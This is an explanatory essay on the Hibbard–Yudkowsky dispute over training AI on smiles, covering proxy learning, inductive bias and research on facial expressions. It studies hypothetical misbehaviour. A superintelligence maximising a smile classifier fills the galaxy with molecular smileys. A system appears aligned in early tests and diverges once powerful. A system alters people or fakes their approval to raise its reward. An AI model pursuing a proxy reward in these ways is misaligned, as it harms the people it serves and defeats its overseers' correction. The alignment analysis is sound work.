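# Whether a machine trained on smiles would learn happiness or only its outward signs

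## The proposal to train machines on smiles, and the objection to it

The smiley-face dispute is a disagreement in AI safety about whether a machine can learn a human value, in this case happiness, from examples of it. In 2001, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison proposed training machines to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then making that recognition the machines' motive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected that such a machine would learn something much shallower than happiness and, once it had the power, would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. The two argued on public mailing lists between 2003 and 2006 and never agreed. People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, still disagree about who was right, partly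 because machines have since become far better at learning human concepts.

### Hibbard's design

Hibbard (2001) set out the idea in *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for a computer graphics journal. He expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years and wanted a better safeguard than Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics. He argued that laws are ambiguous and somebody has to judge how they apply, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Animals learn how to behave, guided by built-in values such as hunger and the avoidance of pain, which reinforce some behaviours and discourage others. Hibbard wanted machines whose built-in value was human happiness.

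The design has two stages. First, engineers build "relatively simple machines" that learn to tell happy people from unhappy ones. The column does not specify an algorithm, but the usual method is supervised learning, which works roughly as follows. People collect recordings of faces and voices, and a person called the labeller gives each recording a label, "happy" or "not happy". A learning program then adjusts its internal settings until its answers match most of the labels. The result is a classifier, a program that takes a new recording and returns one of the two labels or a score between them.

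In the second stage, the classifier would supply the reward for another, far more capable machine. Reward is a number that a learning system receives after it acts, and reinforcement learning is training that makes high-reward behaviour more likely. Hibbard planned to hard-wire the first stage's result into this machine as its "innate emotional values", positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy. The machine would also learn to predict future happiness, and those predictions would count as values too, as could predictions of health and wealth.

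Hibbard saw some of the ways this could go wrong. A machine that maximised average happiness might do so by causing the deaths of unhappy people, so he warned against reducing its values to a single number. His model was a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where they need it. He did not discuss how the classifier would treat cases unlike the ones it learned from. Its training distribution, the range and mix of cases behind the examples, would consist of ordinary people in an ordinary world, where a smiling face and a happy person mostly go together. The smile is a proxy for happiness, meaning something measurable that accompanies what people care about in familiar cases but may not do so elsewhere.

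By 2004 Hibbard had changed the design. In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, he thought a fixed classifier less safe than one that keeps learning, because the world changes and intelligent machines would make it change faster. The new version runs two learning processes side by side. One learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is reinforced when the people it currently recognises agree with it. The other learns how to act, and is reinforced by human happiness as the first process currently recognises it. Hibbard also proposed giving long-term happiness a heavy weight, so that the machine would not cause later misery for the sake of immediate pleasure, and thought unhappiness should probably count for much more than happiness. He suggested that the dead could stay in the calculation at the most unhappy value, to remove the incentive to kill unhappy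 people.

### Tiny smiley faces

Yudkowsky attacked the idea before that revision. In a message that Hibbard quoted and answered in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), Yudkowsky wrote that a euphoria drug would satisfy the trained standard, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He added that the design would appear to work as long as the machine lacked the physical means to replace people with mannequins.

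The best-known version of the objection is in Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He circulated a draft in June 2006 that used Hibbard's 2001 paragraph as an example of technical failure. He explained that other researchers had made similar mistakes, but Hibbard's was in a journal and could be cited. He paired it with a story, perhaps apocryphal, about a US Army neural network, a learning program made of many simple adjustable units. The army wanted it to spot camouflaged tanks, but it learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained on smiling people would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class, and whether a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, that relied on the network's classifications would leave the galaxy "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

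The smileys would be tiny because, if every smile-shaped thing adds to the total reward, a machine can earn more by making specks than by using the same resources to support smiling people. Hibbard had tried to avoid simple totals, but averaging would not obviously fix the design, because a machine could still raise its average by replacing people with smileys.

*The Value Loading Problem* (Yudkowsky, 2015) later spelled out the order of events. The machine first makes existing people smile, and its builders take this as experimental confirmation of their method. It makes the smileys only after it has become capable enough to invent molecular nanotechnology. Early tests would do little to reveal the problem, because a machine that had learned happiness and one that had learned smiles would behave much the same way in that period.

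Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, responded to the draft by saying that he had never proposed the army's kind of network and had moved on from the 2001 design. His main objection was that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build recognition of faces, voices and body language more accurate than any human's, and that such a system would "certainly not be fooled" by molecular smileys. In *Reply to AIRisk*, a web page about the dispute, Hibbard (2006) argued that the scenario contradicts itself because it needs an AI intelligent enough to control a galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face.

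Yudkowsky (2006) answered in the same thread, "The AI *is* the code." The machine does not review its code and reject it if something looks wrong. It would need a standard to judge an outcome a mistake, and in this design the standard is the trained classifier. If the classifier gives molecular smileys a high score, no other motive in the machine counts against them. The outcome looks stupid to the builders because they compare it with what they meant. More training examples would not have helped in time. Early on, the machine cannot make molecular smileys, so no labeller ever marks one as "not a smile". Once it can make them, the labellers' frowns count for little against the vast number of smileys.

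In his second reply, Yudkowsky (2006) separated two abilities that Hibbard had treated as one. A program can easily tell a smiley from a smiling human by comparing the images, but it may not put them in the classes its builders intended. In Yudkowsky's toy example, the training set has three smiles marked "plus" and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car marked "minus". Later the machine encounters two more smiles, three smileys, some galaxies and nanofactories, and more of the animals and boats. One rule puts only the two smiles in "plus", while another also puts the smileys there. Both rules fit the training set perfectly, and the machine cannot tell from the new pictures which one the builders had in mind. *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky's later essay on the exchange, builds on the same gap between examples and concepts, which the next section discusses.

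The charge of contradiction fails, at least against the 2001 design, because a very capable system can run on a crude measure. In that design, engineers first build a simple recogniser, and the galaxy-controlling intelligence belongs to a second machine. Hibbard's 2006 defence replaces the simple recogniser with a superhuman one, which helps only if it is also accurate on things no labeller has judged. How unusual such things are doesn't settle whether they should count, since a smile on a badly burned face is also far from the typical example and most people would want it to count.

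Hibbard had a better reply, which depends on the 2004 revision. In his last long message, Hibbard (2006) wrote that people rely all the time on agreement about how to classify things. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine reinforced for agreeing with humans will learn the human consensus, and that humans clearly agree that a molecular smiley is not a human. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the old design and the new one. He replaced the smileys in his objection with molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!", which would supply the agreement.

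That seems too quick. Under the revision, people can reject the first smiley that appears, a correction the 2001 design lacked. But they have to make that correction before the machine can overwhelm or replace them. The design is also circular, because the recogniser takes its feedback from whatever it currently recognises as human. If it ever mistook a loudspeaker for a human, the loudspeaker's approval would confirm the error. Even with real people in charge, a machine that learns to match their verdicts might learn to predict what they will say, including their mistakes. That separate problem has its own section below.

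Yudkowsky's case is also incomplete, because he showed that the examples permit a rule that accepts smileys but not that a learning method would settle on it. Hibbard (2006) had asked him to show this with either a general demonstration or a fair test case, for which he listed six conditions. They included recognition as accurate as any human's, continual relearning, and a model of what produces long-term happiness in each person. Yudkowsky compared the list to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic and said it had nothing to do with his criticism. But which of the permitted rules a learner adopts is largely an empirical question, and in 2006 neither of them had experiments on it.

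Hibbard offered human babies as evidence. A baby starts with simple values about warmth, milk and smiles, he wrote in 2003, and as its mind develops, those values become attached to a rich model of its mother. He himself responded to the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and it never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. So humans, at least, can come to value the person behind the smile. Whether a machine would do the same depends on how much of that result comes from learning in general and how much from evolved traits that babies are born with.

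### Where "faciness" comes from

The dispute resumed in 2022 in the comments on a LessWrong copy of Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), which lists holes in the argument that superhuman AI threatens humanity's survival. One commenter described Yudkowsky's prediction as a machine that learns a superficial concept of "faciness", meaning whatever makes something look like a smiling face, instead of happiness. On this reading, the objection was a claim about what machines can learn from examples, and the success of modern neural networks counts against it. The commenter pointed to the longer version of Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), which describes the machine as having a utility function of "smiles". A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how desirable they are.

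A second commenter thought this got the history wrong. Yudkowsky's point, on that view, had always been that a superintelligence would know perfectly well what people care about and would have no reason to act on it. Pressed for detail, the second commenter broke the case against Hibbard into separate claims:

- Weak AI systems will struggle to learn a concept as complicated as happiness.
- By the time a system does understand what people want, they will have lost much of their control over its training.
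- Even with a perfectly clear concept in hand, nobody knows how to make it a system's goal. The stock example is a machine that maximises diamond, which is far easier to define than happiness.

The first commenter accepted the first two claims but thought the second was irrelevant, since Hibbard wanted to install the value early. The two commenters disagreed about the third. The first commenter argued that if a model has learned a clear concept, getting a system to optimise for it is straightforward. The second commenter denied that anyone knew how to turn a classifier into a goal, and added that the classifier would in any case learn "things that look happy to humans".

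The 2006 messages support parts of both readings. In Hibbard's design the classifier supplies the motive, so if it learns the wrong concept, the machine has the wrong motive. The toy example with the smileys is also plainly about learning. But the second machine builds its own model of the world as well, and that model could contain an excellent account of human happiness that has no effect on the reward, which would still depend on faciness.

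### Five cases and three questions

The word "happiness" is too vague for testing what a machine has learned. Yudkowsky's unfinished wiki entry *Happiness maximizer* sketches a progression from smiley faces through pleasure and happiness to "true happiness". A slightly longer progression makes it easier to say how far a learned rule has got.

| Case | Smile visible? | Living person? | Good feeling? | Would the person endorse it on reflection? |
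|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley shape | yes | no | no | no |
| Real smile | yes | yes | yes | usually |
| Forced smile | yes | yes | no | no |
| Drugged pleasure | usually | yes | yes | mostly not |
| Happiness as people would endorse it | not always | yes | yes, over time | yes |

Faciness accepts the first three cases and usually the fourth, but it misses a contented person with a straight face. A rule that requires a living person excludes the smileys but still accepts the forced smile. A rule that detects pleasure rejects the forced smile but accepts the drug. A robust concept sorts all five as intended, even when the cases look nothing like the training examples or were chosen because they score highly.

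Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, had objected that Hibbard's machine could find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard (2006) replied that most people would not recognise that as long-term life satisfaction, because they look for an active life with love, meaningful work and curious conversation. He claimed that his machine would recognise this too, which is a lot to expect from training that began with faces and voices.

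These exchanges mix three questions. Does training give the machine a robust concept of happiness? If so, does the machine's behaviour follow that concept or something else it has learned? Is happiness the right goal in the first place? The discussion below covers the first two.

On the third, Powell thought that no patch could fix a machine whose only motive was to make people happy, because a decent person also cares about what people say they want. Hibbard answered that what people say is part of how they express their happiness, and that concern for other people's happiness drove the most moral conduct he saw. He later gave up the proposal for a related reason. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded that a machine rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would alter people to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley-face argument and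 called it moot. But the smiley-face argument is that the machine would not recognise life satisfaction correctly, whereas the error he admitted arises even if it does. The altered people might really be satisfied, and even a perfect classifier would then give them a high score.

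## Why labelled examples do not settle which concept is learned

Yudkowsky gave his fullest account of the gap between examples and concepts in *Magical Categories*. The essay does not set out its argument in steps, but it comes to this:

1. A concept, in machine learning, is a rule that sorts every possible case into "yes" or "no".
2. Labels fix the answer only for the cases that people have labelled, which are a tiny share of the possible ones.
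3. So a great many concepts agree with every label and disagree with one another about the remaining cases.
4. A learner chooses among those concepts by its own built-in preferences, which researchers call its inductive bias.
5. People judge unfamiliar cases partly by their values, including values that played no part in the labelling, and nothing ensures that a learner's inductive bias will lead it to the same judgements.
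6. A machine with advanced technology will meet or create cases unlike any that its builders labelled.

A machine can match every label, and keep matching people's answers on more examples of the same kind, yet still sort later cases in a way its builders would reject.

The first three steps are close to arithmetic. The disagreements are mostly about how learners choose and how much the values matter.

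### Counting the concepts

Suppose a machine records only whether a picture contains a smile shape, whether it shows a living person, and whether the scene is outdoors. That allows 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of picture. A concept classifies each kind as "happy" or "not happy", so there are 2^8 = 256 possible concepts. A labeller then labels the four kinds that show a living person.

| Smile shape? | Living person? | Outdoors? | Label |
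|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | happy |
| yes | yes | no | happy |
| no | yes | yes | not happy |
| no | yes | no | not happy |
| yes | no | yes | none |
| yes | no | no | none |
| no | no | yes | none |
| no | no | no | none |

Each label rules out half of the remaining concepts, so four labels reduce 256 to 16. There is one for each way of filling in the four empty rows in the bottom half of the table. One of these concepts is faciness, which marks every row with a smile shape "happy". Another is "smiling living person", which marks all four empty rows "not happy". Most of the rest are arbitrary, such as a rule that accepts smiling people and also any lifeless outdoor scene without a smile.

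Another million pictures of living people would not help, because they would only repeat the top four rows. Labels alone can single out one concept only if they cover all eight kinds of object.

With *n* yes/no attributes there are 2^n possible objects and 2^(2^n) possible concepts. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, notes that forty attributes allow more than a trillion objects. A learner open to every possible concept would have to see the label for every one of those objects to identify the right concept.

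The same essay shows how real learners avoid this problem. It describes days by their sky, temperature, humidity and wind, which gives 24 possible days and 2^24 = 16,777,216 concepts of a good day for tennis. A learner that considers only rules of the form "warm and humid, whatever the sky and wind" has 109 to choose from. With one more yes/no attribute it has 325, which nine examples can narrow to one if each rules out half of what is left. But this learner cannot express "sunny or warm", so it will never find that rule if it is the right one. Yudkowsky concluded that learning is nearly all inductive bias, because a learner excludes far more concepts before it sees any data than the data ever exclude.

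*Magical Categories* counts the concepts that could sort black-or-white images 256 pixels on a side. Each image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits, and 2^(2^65536) concepts that sort them. (Online copies of the essay have lost the superscripts and give the number of images as 265536.) No image has a 65,537th bit that marks it as a positive example, because an image is positive only relative to some concept, and that concept is in the labeller's head.

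### Two ways to sort the smiles

The essay also reworks the toy example from the 2006 exchange, this time with frowns. The machine trains on three smiles labelled "yes" and eight other pictures labelled "no". Later, as a superintelligence, it encounters eleven new pictures.

| Pictures | Label | Intended sorting | Rival sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 smiles | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 frowns, 2 cats, a boat, a car | no | no | no |
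| 1 new smile | none | yes | yes |
| 2 new frowns, 2 cats, 2 galaxies, 2 nanofactories | none | no | no |
| 2 molecular smileys | none | no | yes |

Both sortings match all eleven labels and differ only on the smileys, which nobody labelled. There are 2^11 = 2,048 ways to sort the new pictures, and all of them fit the training data.

The frowns rule out "any human face" as the concept, but they do not exclude smileys. If anything, contrasting smiles with frowns draws a learner's attention to the shape of the mouth, which smileys copy.

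Adding smileys to the training set with the label "no" would teach the machine to exclude smileys, but Yudkowsky argued that builders cannot list every borderline case beforehand. He gave two more examples, a very realistic tiny sculpture of a face and a small software agent whose happiness counter someone has set to an absurdly large number.

### The tank story

Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with the story of the army's tank detector. In the story, researchers took 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a network on half of each set until it classified every picture correctly, and it then classified all the remaining pictures correctly too. But when the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance.

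Testing on held-back examples is the standard way to check whether a network has merely memorised its training set. The network passed this test because the held-back pictures had the same link between tanks and cloudy weather. Yudkowsky called the story a parable "which might or might not be fact".

The tank story is almost certainly not true. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern collected more than twenty tellings for *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, and they disagree about nearly every detail, including the decade, whose tanks they were, and whether the giveaway was clouds, shadows or how the film was developed. None of them can be traced to a report of the experiment. The earliest printed version Gwern found is in a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two critics of AI research. They called it a legend, but Hubert Dreyfus retold it in a book that year without calling it one.

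The tank story probably grew out of a question at a conference. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, told Yudkowsky in 2013 that about half a century earlier he had heard a talk on a network that detected tanks, and had suggested from the audience that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone confirmed his suggestion. Gwern's best candidate for the research is a project by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall in the early 1960s. By Kanal's account, it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, and a preliminary study for the project describes an image-processing step that removes overall brightness.

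So the tank story is not evidence of how often networks fail like this. Gwern thinks brightness would be unlikely to cause such a failure now, since engineers routinely vary the brightness of training pictures and usually start from a network already trained on a million or more varied images.

There are better-attested cases. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, recalled a friend in Italy whose machine could tell Bach's chorales from those of conservatory students. Minsky noticed that the two sets of scores had different notes in one bottom corner of the page, and his friend confirmed that the machine was using them. Gwern also cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, in which a car recogniser trained on one image collection fell from 57% accuracy to 36% when tested on another, a serious loss, though it had plainly learned something about cars.

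### Borders that depend on values

Better examples can correct a biased training set. If it includes some tanks photographed in sunshine, the weather rule no longer fits the labels. But Yudkowsky thought that for words like "happy" and "good", no set of familiar examples could determine the answer in some new cases, because people judge those cases by values that were not needed to judge the familiar ones.

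His example was Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose husband and parents fought in court over whether to withdraw the feeding tube that kept her alive. Suppose a machine learns "living" and "dead" from labelled pictures of people in ancient Greece. Nobody there was on life support, so the labellers never have to decide whether breathing matters more than having a working mind. Two labellers who disagree about Schiavo would agree on every picture, so even a perfect learner could not tell from their labels how their views differ.

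Two people may agree about who is happy in every photograph from a wedding or a funeral, but disagree about whether someone on a permanent euphoria drug is happy.

Yudkowsky added that people rarely notice their values at work in such judgements. Hibbard found it obvious that a molecular smiley is not a smile, but he was thinking about what he wanted a machine to produce. Someone classifying artworks might say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, though she is only paint. Yudkowsky used the term "fallacy of magical categories" for the mistake of treating a simple word as if a machine could learn everything people use it for from a few labelled examples. He thought the solution had to go beyond both labelled data and written definitions, but left it for another occasion.

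This part of the argument applies much better to a drug that makes people content than to smileys. A tiny smiley is not happy, because happiness is a feeling and the smiley has none. Seeing this takes no moral reflection. It is a fact about the world, like the fact that tanks also exist in sunshine. The training labels may never have tested for it, but labelled dolls, statues and smileys would go some way towards teaching it. A reader made a similar complaint under the essay, calling the smileys far less plausible than the tank story and proposing instead a machine that puts a contentment drug in the water supply. People may not have decided whether drugged contentment counts as happiness, and until they do, no labeller can supply a settled answer.

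Still, a machine could learn from more than labelled pictures. People have argued in print about life support and pleasure drugs for decades, and those arguments bear on the disputed cases.

### What the count leaves open

The counting argument shows that labels alone guarantee nothing about unseen cases. Mathematicians have made this point exact in the no-free-lunch theorems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes one version, in which every learner gets 50% of unseen yes/no cases right, averaged over all possible ways of labelling the world. The three-attribute table shows why: a lifeless outdoor smile counts as "happy" under eight of the 16 surviving concepts and not under the other eight, so either guess is wrong under half of them.

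Happiness is one of an astronomical number of concepts that fit the labelled examples, but a learner is almost certain to miss it only if all those concepts are equally likely to be learned. In that case, faciness is just as unlikely. A learner that picked at random would give meaningless answers about new photographs and would immediately fail on ordinary smiling people. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the machine does well for a long time and then prefers smileys. For that to happen, the learner needs a strong bias towards regular rules, and the bias has to favour the wrong one.

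Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope make the general point in the AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), while disputing a different claim, that AI systems will probably scheme against their makers because there are more ways to be a schemer than not. They reply that the same reasoning would have ruled out modern machine learning. One of their examples is a network trained on 992 of 100 million four-digit addition problems. Among all the functions that get those 992 right, the share that gets even half of the others right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute, yet the network learned to add.

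Networks can learn bad rules. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit their examples and fail on everything else. Those networks were almost perfect on the training set but close to chance on new cases, where ordinarily trained networks scored 98.5%.

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) in effect tested the three-attribute example with seven attributes. Seven attributes give 128 objects and 2^128 possible concepts. Labels for 64 of the objects leave 2^64 concepts that fit, or about 20 billion billion. A learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance on the other 64 objects, but neural networks did far better whenever the true rule was simple.

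All this supports learning from examples in general, but it gives less support to Hibbard's proposal. The unseen addition problems were of the same kind as those in training, and the tank network also passed that sort of test. Belrose and Pope also mention research by John Miller and colleagues, who found across many tasks that a model's performance on its training data predicts its performance on fairly different data. That is encouraging for ordinary changes in the data, but a machine that searches for whatever scores highest is a harder test. Goldblum and colleagues treat failures on adversarial or unfamiliar inputs as separate from what the theorems address.

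Two readers of *Magical Categories* disagreed about whether simplicity could settle which concept is learned. One thought that Yudkowsky's argument, followed through, would mean that learning from examples can never work, when it often does. This reader said the obvious way to choose between rules that fit equally well is to take the less complex one. The other asked whether "tank" or "cloudy" is less complex, and noted that an anti-tank unit and a solar power company would want different answers from the same photographs. The second reader has the stronger argument. A preference for simple rules makes learning possible, but it helps the machine's builders only if the concept they want is among the simpler ones that fit. If a smile shape takes less to specify than a feeling, the same preference favours the smile shape.

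A commenter suggested that a machine could ask a human about unusual cases instead of classifying them itself. In the three-attribute example, the machine would ask about a lifeless smile because its 16 surviving concepts disagree about it, but they also disagree about every other unlabelled object. With real images, a machine that kept every concept open would have to ask about each new photograph of an ordinary smile. To ask only about the unusual ones, it would already need to be good at telling which differences matter. And if its internal description of a picture omits the feature people care about, as a colour-blind viewer misses colour, it will not detect anything unusual to ask about.

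### Shane Legg's objection

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, also replied in the comments. He agreed that happy faces would be a bad goal, but he thought a superintelligence was "not that stupid" and could not arrive at this goal by accident, through failing to understand how a smile differs from a happy person.

Legg's reason was that he thought intelligence depended on forming reliable deep abstractions, meaning general concepts that capture real structure in the world and help with a wide range of goals. The tank network had learned from scratch, using a few examples with an obvious bias. He expected a machine that had taken in vast amounts of information from many sources to avoid such errors with common categories and to form good models of happiness, kindness and wisdom. He accepted that having these models would not make them the machine's goals, but suspected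 that people could open up its "brain", find the concepts and use them.

Yudkowsky answered that more than one deep abstraction fits a given example. It is reasonable to group an apple with other red things, other products of evolution or other economic resources. A photograph of a laughing woman is likewise an example of a mouth shape, a friendly signal and a good mood, and a learner cannot work out from depth alone which of these the label refers to. He added that a machine rewarded for smiles would keep pursuing them however well it understood the difference between smiles and happiness.

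He then compared values to poisons. Nobody could work out which substances are poisons by grouping similar ones together, because the answer depends on what each one does inside a human body. In the same way, he thought, what counts as "right" depends on the whole machinery of human morality. Legg pointed out that he knew hemlock was poisonous without ever having seen any, because he had heard how Socrates died. He added that people constantly express their morals, in soap operas, in politics and on the phone to a friend after a break-up, and that a machine has to understand those morals to predict people.

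Yudkowsky granted that the machine would model what people believe and how they react. But cocaine and flawed arguments also get people to say yes, and a machine that only predicts reactions does not need to discount agreement obtained in these ways. It also does not need to work out what people would want if they knew all the facts. If Bob believes that a safe he cannot open contains a diamond, his belief helps to predict what he will do, whether or not the diamond is there. Legg replied that he was talking about human morality as it currently is, though he suspected that a superintelligence would also think about how to extend it.

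Each of them seems right about part of happiness. Feelings, unlike the diamond, change what people do, so a machine can predict people better if it distinguishes a real smile from a forced one, and either from a drawing. But if people never reflect at length on whether they would endorse a drugged life, the answer they would have reached has no effect on how they behave, and a machine could predict them perfectly without working it out.

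## How well a smile shows that someone is happy

The problems described so far arise in cases nobody has labelled, even if every label is correct. But the labels can also be wrong, because a labeller deciding whether the person in a photograph is happy has little to go on except the smile. How much this matters depends on what "happy" means and on how often happiness and smiling occur together.

### Which kinds of happiness a face could show

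The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Happiness* (2011) separates two senses of the word. In one, a happy life is a life that goes well for the person living it, which is a judgement of value. In the other, happiness is a state of mind. Hibbard wanted machines to recognise the second, and philosophers have three main accounts of it:

- Hedonism identifies happiness with a person's balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience.
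- The emotional state theory identifies it with the person's emotional condition as a whole, moods included, so that it is roughly the opposite of depression or anxiety.
- The life satisfaction theory identifies it with a favourable attitude towards one's life as a whole.

Hybrid theories combine these accounts. They often agree, but the encyclopedia describes people they would classify differently. Someone in deep distress may keep busy enough that most of her moments are pleasant, though she cries in a few quiet ones. A hedonist might have to call her happy, but an emotional state theorist would not. An artist may suffer a great deal and still wholeheartedly affirm a life that includes that suffering.

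A smile lasts a few seconds and at best shows that the moment is pleasant. Hedonists think happiness is made up of pleasant moments, so a machine that watched someone for long enough could try to add them up. Months of watching might also reveal something about a person's emotional condition. But life satisfaction is a judgement, and no particular facial expression goes with it. The artist's face, for example, would mostly show the suffering. Hibbard said in 2006 that his machine would aim at long-term life satisfaction, which is the kind of happiness that faces reveal least.

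### How often the feeling and the face go together

How well a smile shows momentary happiness depends on how often people smile when they are happy, which psychologists call reliability, and how rarely they smile when they are not, which they call specificity. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence on both for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. In a typical experiment, researchers show people something likely to provoke an emotion, such as a film clip, ask them what they feel, and record how their faces move.

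The largest analysis in the review combined 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes, and the figure was no higher than 35% for any emotion. The correlation between the strength of the expression and the measure of emotion averaged .31, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) reported similar results in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* Their average co-occurrence score was .13 when they required the full expression and .23 when they also counted partial ones, and the correlation in intensity was .30.

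The 22% is an average over six emotions, not the share of happy moments in which people smile. The expected face for happiness is a Duchenne smile, in which the mouth turns up, the cheeks rise and the eyes crinkle, and ordinary smiles are presumably more common. Happiness also tends to match its expected face better than most emotions do. Emotion Researcher's *Moving on from the Basic Emotion Theory of Facial Expressions* cites a study of three-year-olds filmed during emotional episodes, in which the standard joy face appeared in up to 27% of cases, against 11% for fear, 5% for surprise and none for anger. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) reports that when actors portrayed 13 emotions in response to detailed scenarios, happiness was one of only three that they showed with moderate reliability and specificity.

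Very happy people often don't produce a Duchenne smile. Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches. Only 8 of 55 winners in the first study and 25 of 119 in the second smiled this way. Interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

Much less is known about a smile's specificity, which depends on how often people smile without being happy. Barrett and colleagues found that most studies do not report how often people make the expected face without feeling the emotion. This is a problem for anyone labelling photographs, because they have to infer a feeling from a smile.

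Crinkled eyes long seemed to distinguish happy smiles from others. *The Duchenne smile*, a classic study of people watching films, found that smiles with crinkled eyes were more frequent during pleasant films than unpleasant ones and went with reports of positive emotion, while other smiles did not. In *Reconsidering the Duchenne Smile*, Girard, Shandar and colleagues tested the idea on 751 smiles from 136 people. The participants smiled while hearing a joke, improvising a song and singing it loudly, sitting near a dartboard as someone threw darts at it, and holding a hand in ice water. After each task they rated how happy, joyful or amused they had felt. These ratings correlated at .28 with the strength of the smile at the mouth and at .21 with the strength of the eye movement. When the researchers controlled for the strength of the smile at the mouth, the apparent effect of the eyes shrank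 by 64%, which suggests that crinkled eyes are mostly a side effect of smiling hard.

That experiment compared only stronger and weaker smiles, so it probably understates how much an observer can learn from seeing a smile rather than a straight face. But it casts doubt on the idea that looking closely enough at the eyes will reveal which smiles are real.

### The dispute over how much faces reveal

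Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions "do not reliably co-occur" with their predicted expressions. Other emotion researchers have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same analyses. They also object that leaving amusement out of the main analysis of happiness made the link between happiness and smiling look weaker than it is.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "reliably". A link can be reliable in the sense that studies consistently find it, yet be too weak to show how a particular person feels. Barrett and colleagues accept that people smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but they deny that people smile often enough when happy, or rarely enough otherwise, to justify inferring a person's emotional state from the face. A weak but consistent link can be enough for someone studying whether smiles evolved to express happiness, but a machine's reward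 can't depend on each smile unless the link is strong enough to judge individual cases.

There is also good evidence that facial expressions are far from arbitrary. Cowen and colleagues, in a study described by Bownds (2020), used neural networks to look for 16 types of facial expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries. Each type tended to appear in particular contexts, such as weddings, fireworks or sporting competitions, and 70% of these associations held across 12 regions of the world. This makes it unlikely that each culture invents its own expressions. It is weaker evidence about feelings, since wedding guests smile for the photographer whether or not they are enjoying themselves.

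In another project, participants did report what they felt. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) used a neural network to analyse 45,231 recordings of people's faces as they reacted to videos, and found 12 dimensions of expression that distinguish emotional experiences. A network that analyses the whole moving face can evidently use more than the few standard expressions in the older studies.

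Expressions also match feelings more closely when researchers follow the same people through the same kind of event. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions* (2024) reports a correlation of .58 between how positive tennis players felt after winning a point and how positive their expressions were. This compares each player with himself or herself, which removes differences in how much people show their feelings. Sport may be unusually favourable, because nobody expects a player to hide a good mood after a winning shot. Even so, Barrett and her critics could both accept that an observer can learn more from a smile if they know the person and the situation. Hibbard's first stage, as he described it in 2001, had no such knowledge built in.

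### Labels for the face and labels for the feeling

A labeller who sees only a photograph can label the person in it as smiling, but can only guess whether the person felt happy.

Emotion research has often failed to distinguish looking happy from being happy. In *Faking It Isn't Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) separate three questions: which faces people make when they feel something, how accurately others read the feeling, and how others respond to a face's appearance, whatever the person feels. They note that about two-thirds of face perception studies between 2000 and 2020 used pictures from four sources. Most of those pictures show people who moved their facial muscles as instructed or acted out an emotion that the photographer named. When a viewer calls such a face "happy" and the researcher marks the answer as correct, the person in the picture may not have felt happy.

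People who label faces can agree almost completely and still be describing only how the faces look, not what the people feel. As Dawel and colleagues point out, people agree very well about the emotion in an emoticon, even though an emoticon feels nothing.

Smiles are particularly hard to judge because posed ones look sincere. Dawel and colleagues asked people to rate pictures from the four sources from "completely fake" to "completely genuine", with 16 people rating each picture. On average across the sources, 68% of the angry faces were rated as fake, but only 7% of the happy ones. The happy faces in one source were spontaneous, but the posed smiles in the other three looked nearly as genuine. Labellers can detect some false smiles. In *The role of emotion-related individual differences in enjoyment and masking smile judgment* (2023), participants answered "really happy" more often for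 enjoyment smiles than for smiles mixed with signs of anger, sadness, fear or disgust. Labellers will usually mistake a forced smile without such signs for a genuine one.

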